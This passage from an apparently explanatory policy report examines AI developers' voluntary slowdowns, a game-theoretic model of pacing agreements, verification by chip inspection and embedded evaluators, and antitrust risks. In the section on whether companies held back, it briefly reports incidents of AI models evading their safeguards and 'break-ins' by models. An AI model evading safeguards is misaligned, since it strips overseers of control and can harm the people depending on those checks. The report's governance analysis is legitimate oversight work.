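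OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one. OpenAI promised to publish its progress on this measure even though rivals could learn from it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of this kind in an earlier essay, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

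Publishing the numbers is a small but real concession. However, outsiders can't verify them because they come from OpenAI's internal code. Pachocki also admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes these problems and notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei thinks self-regulation isn't enough, so he wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block dangerous models.

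### Were the companies holding back?

The table compares the main promises and steps by what outsiders can know about them.

| Promise or step | Who can check | Cost to the company | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | OpenAI | None so far | OpenAI has never invoked it |
| 2023 White House commitments | Anyone, but only from what companies publish | Mostly unknown | Public evidence for about half |
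| Seoul frameworks | Anyone can check publication | Small for publishing, large for holding back a model | Many companies didn't publish one |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators | Risk to trade secrets | In part |
| OpenAI's September pause | Mainly OpenAI | "Real", by its own account | Yes, by its own account |
| White House Accord | Outside auditors, without a common method | Unknown | Too early to tell |
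| Anthropic's training delay | Mainly Anthropic | At least six weeks, by its own account | Due to last until January |

OpenAI's September pause came just after a model had evaded its safeguards. That incident explains the pause well, since a company might stop after such an event simply to protect itself. Anthropic says its own delay was not a response to an incident, and no known incident contradicts this. But both Anthropic and its rivals had disclosed break-ins by their models, including several at Anthropic since July, so it may have acted partly because the whole industry had become more worried. If so, its restraint may fade after a few months without an incident, as contributions did in the Spanish experiments when the risk fell.

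Commercial interest is harder to rule out. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after listing its shares in an offering that raised $81 billion. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise gives no sign that investors punished Anthropic for the delay, but it doesn't show that they liked it either, because share prices move for many reasons. Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which could reduce its sales.

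Anthropic might also have lost little of its lead through the delay. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that OpenAI had lost about the same amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, neither company fell behind the other, though both lost ground to other developers. The same commenter thought that Anthropic was less worried about Chinese companies catching up because those companies now found it harder to copy American models. Both points suggest that Anthropic slowed down when doing so put its lead at unusually little risk, which fits a policy of holding back only while it is ahead.

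Another commenter asked whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished training several models and planned to spend the next few weeks refining them anyway. METR's findings make this a reasonable suspicion, since Anthropic had completed a training run as recently as September or October. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. That is some protection, but the employee would have to know the original schedule and be willing to risk her job.

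Most plausibly, both companies held back somewhat, OpenAI because of an incident and Anthropic at a time when its lead made waiting easier. A shared norm may have contributed, but the order of events can't show this, because the same frightening incidents could have influenced both. Altman and Brockman's essay suggests that any such norm is weak, because norms depend on expecting others to comply and OpenAI says it doesn't know what its rivals are doing.

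Independent evaluators could settle some of these questions by comparing Anthropic's training plans from before the delay with its computing records from November to January. Anthropic could also publish the standard its security and alignment work must meet before training begins. The best test would come if a rival released a stronger model in December and Anthropic's safety work was still unfinished in January, because waiting longer would then hurt Anthropic much more than the first six weeks did.

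## Working out whether an agreement to slow down would hold

Anthropic set its own delay and can end it whenever it likes. In a pacing agreement, several developers or states would promise each other to limit how fast they develop the most capable systems, and each would be tempted to break the promise. Courts probably couldn't hold American and Chinese companies to it, so the agreement would have to be self-enforcing, like Barrett's treaties. Whether it would hold depends largely on how quickly the others would catch a cheater.

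### How long cheating can stay secret

Suppose two developers agree to hold back, and each gets *R* a month while both do. If one secretly speeds up, it gets *T* a month, which is more than *R*, until the other finds out after *k* months. From then on both race openly and each get *P* a month, which is less than *R*.

Developers give less weight to later months, partly because the race may be over by then. Let δ (delta) be the weight a developer gives next month compared with this one. A patient developer that thinks the race has a 10 percent chance of ending each month has a δ of 0.9.

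Keeping the agreement is worth *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth (*T*(1 − δᵏ) + *P*δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating when

δᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

If *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, values chosen only for illustration, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.9, restraint is worth 30 in total. Cheating is worth 28.7 if discovery takes six months and 30.9 if it takes seven, so the agreement holds only if discovery takes six months or less. If δ is 0.8, the limit is three months.

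A norm can lengthen these limits. Suppose each month of cheating lowers the cheater's payoff by 1, because some of its engineers object and work less willingly. *T* then falls from 5 to 4, and the right side of the condition falls to 1/3.

| δ | Average months left in the race, if δ reflects only the chance of its ending | Longest safe delay without the norm | Longest safe delay with the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
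| 0.95 | 20 | 13 months | 21 months |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 months | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 months | 4 months |

The norm adds eight months for detecting cheaters in the first row, but only one month in the last. An agreement made late in the race therefore has to rely mostly on catching cheaters quickly.

The norm also decides the outcome only within a certain range of discovery times, which is seven to ten months when δ is 0.9. The agreement holds without the norm if evaluators would catch a cheater in two months, and it fails even with the norm if they would need a year. Outsiders can't disapprove of cheating until they find out about it, so the monthly penalty has to come from people inside the company who know what it is doing.

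### Why the real limits may be shorter

The condition assumes that a cheater goes back to an equal race once the other developer finds out. In reality, the cheater would keep whatever it had built. If its lead made open racing worth 2 a month to it instead of 1, the limits without a norm would fall from six months to three at a δ of 0.9, and from three to one at 0.8.

Faster progress has a similar effect. If AI research doubled in speed, the race would end sooner, and a six-month limit would shrink to about three months.

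A known end date makes an agreement even less likely to hold. If both developers knew which month would be the last, they would both cheat in it, because neither could be punished afterwards. They would then have nothing to lose by cheating in the month before, and so on back to the start. Ending the agreement when developers meet some standard of safety, at a time nobody can predict, is safer than ending it on a fixed date.

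Fear of disaster makes cheating less attractive. If a developer thinks that speeding up alone is so dangerous that *T* is lower than *R*, it has no reason to cheat, however long it could hide the cheating. This is the assurance game again, and the main task is to reassure each developer that the others will keep to the agreement.

### What outsiders could see

Amodei has suggested limiting the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Computing power is probably the easiest of these to check, because a data centre's electricity use roughly indicates how much computing it does, though not what the computing is for.

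In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed checking compliance by inspecting AI chips. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training, and inspectors would compare the records from a random sample of chips with the training runs the developer had declared. If a secret run used 5 percent of a company's chips and inspectors checked 60 chips a month, they would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip used in that run. But inspectors could sample only the chips they knew about, so they could miss any that had changed hands in secret. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, helped to supply restricted chips to China.

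Using AI to improve AI is harder to see from outside, because much of it looks like ordinary programming. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to pace AI development, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

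Evaluators who are always present might notice an undeclared training run within weeks, but evaluators who visit only occasionally would be much slower. METR's recent investigation of Anthropic took 12 weeks from its start to the published report. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. If evaluators checked a pacing agreement on that schedule, a company that began cheating just after an audit could go undiscovered for about a year. That is too long for the agreement to hold in the example with a δ of 0.9, even with the norm.

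Evaluators also have to report their findings to someone who will act on them. Under the White House Accord, a committee of the audited company's own board reviews the auditors' reports, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). An auditor could therefore find a breach without rivals learning of it.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would give evaluators 72 hours to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the Department of Commerce, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. But a company could exceed an agreed limit on the pace of AI development for months without creating an imminent risk, so evaluators would need a separate duty to report breaches of the limit.

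### What would happen to a cheater

In the example, the only penalty for cheating is that everyone goes back to racing. This hurts the punishers too. If they think racing could end in catastrophe, they may prefer to forgive, and anyone who expects forgiveness won't be deterred from cheating.

A penalty that falls only on the cheater is easier to believe. In the example, a single fine of 10 on discovery, equal to the gain from two months of cheating, would raise the limit from six months to eight at a δ of 0.9, and from three to four at 0.8. The fine raises the limit by less than the norm does at 0.9, and by the same amount at 0.8.

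Anthropic's bill contains no penalty for going too fast. According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if officials could foresee that it would soon cause losses above $1 billion, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Even then, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to block it.

Charlie Bullock, who studies AI law, thinks Anthropic's bill is weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write rules. But he says it gives auditors a continuing role and better access to information. Mowshowitz quotes this assessment in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* and suspects Anthropic of protecting itself from enforcement. Bullock suggests Anthropic may have worried that a president could abuse emergency powers against a company he disliked. Anthropic's bill would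 do more to uncover violations quickly, while the FRONTIER Act would do more to impose consequences when they are found. An agreement to slow down needs both. Congress had not passed either bill by late November.

### Developers who haven't signed

A developer outside the agreement can undermine it by catching up, which makes restraint less valuable to the members. If *R* falls from 3 to 2.5, the limits without a norm drop from six months to four at a δ of 0.9, and from three to two at 0.8. If *R* falls as low as *P*, the members will abandon the agreement however quickly they can catch cheaters.

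How soon outsiders catch up depends on how far ahead the members are and how much they slow down. Suppose American developers are a year ahead of Chinese ones and slow to half their old pace, while the Chinese developers match the old American pace. The Americans would lose their lead in two years, or in four if they slowed by only a quarter. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead. Members would still have to keep measuring the gap.

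Amodei wants to protect the US lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and Congress may tighten those restrictions before new members take their seats in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such restrictions could keep an American agreement stable for longer but make a global one harder to reach. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily objected that this "club" had written its rules before saying who was invited, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

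New companies could also fall outside the rules. Anthropic's June framework, on which it based the bill, covers developers of very large models only if their AI revenue exceeds $500 million a year or their AI research budget exceeds $1 billion a year. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget would be exempt, however large its models. Such thresholds spare small companies the expense of audits, but a pacing agreement that used them could leave out a serious competitor.

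### Why a slowdown can look like a cartel

American companies that agree to slow down may also be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to slow down as a plain limit on output, and that safety arguments would then be unlikely to make it legal.

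In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected this safety defence because it rested on the idea that competition itself was harmful.

The features that make a pacing agreement self-enforcing also make it resemble a cartel. Members have to learn about each other's plans and respond when one of them goes too fast, much as oil producers in a cartel watch each other's output. Companies face less antitrust risk if they share safety research and each set their own timetable, but that doesn't commit anyone to slow down. Each company can also admit outside evaluators without coordinating with competitors.

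On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs claim the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on the day Amodei published his September essay and the leaders of the other three publicly endorsed it. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

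In November, a federal judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The decision doesn't settle whether the companies broke the law. The subscribers still have to show that public support for an essay amounted to an agreement, and they may struggle to prove that it harmed them. In another case, a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search deals had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would have existed without the deals, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). METR's finding that Anthropic was speeding up could help the company in court.

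Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Altman has said that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption to start working with others on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that leading companies could use the combination to keep competitors out. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress was still working on that bill in November.

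Government guidance looks more likely than a broad exemption. The Justice Department has reportedly considered it, and one of its officials pointed to a 2014 statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Similar guidance could make it safer to warn a rival about a dangerous fault, but wouldn't necessarily cover an agreement to slow down. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many of them welcomed guidance. One noted that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that reduce competition. Guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the subscribers', although courts might find it persuasive.

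A law that set the limits itself would avoid much of this problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with its rivals. It could also bind new entrants and punish cheaters without restarting the race. Companies can campaign for such a law together, since American courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims.

### Questions to ask about any pacing agreement

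| Question | Sign that the agreement is failing |
|---|---|
| What would members do differently because of it? | They meet every limit without changing a training plan |
| How soon would the others learn of a breach? | News of breaches comes from leaks and journalists, months late |
| What would a cheater lose, and who would impose the penalty? | After the first breach, members loosen the limit and punish nobody |
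| Does cheating cost anything while it is secret? | Staff who object to hidden work lose influence, and others stop objecting |
| How long do members think the race will last? | They refuse to commit beyond their next model |
| Are outsiders catching up? | Members cite an outsider's progress each time they ask for an exception |
| Can members legally share what the checks require? | Their lawyers stop the exchange, and the checks continue without it |
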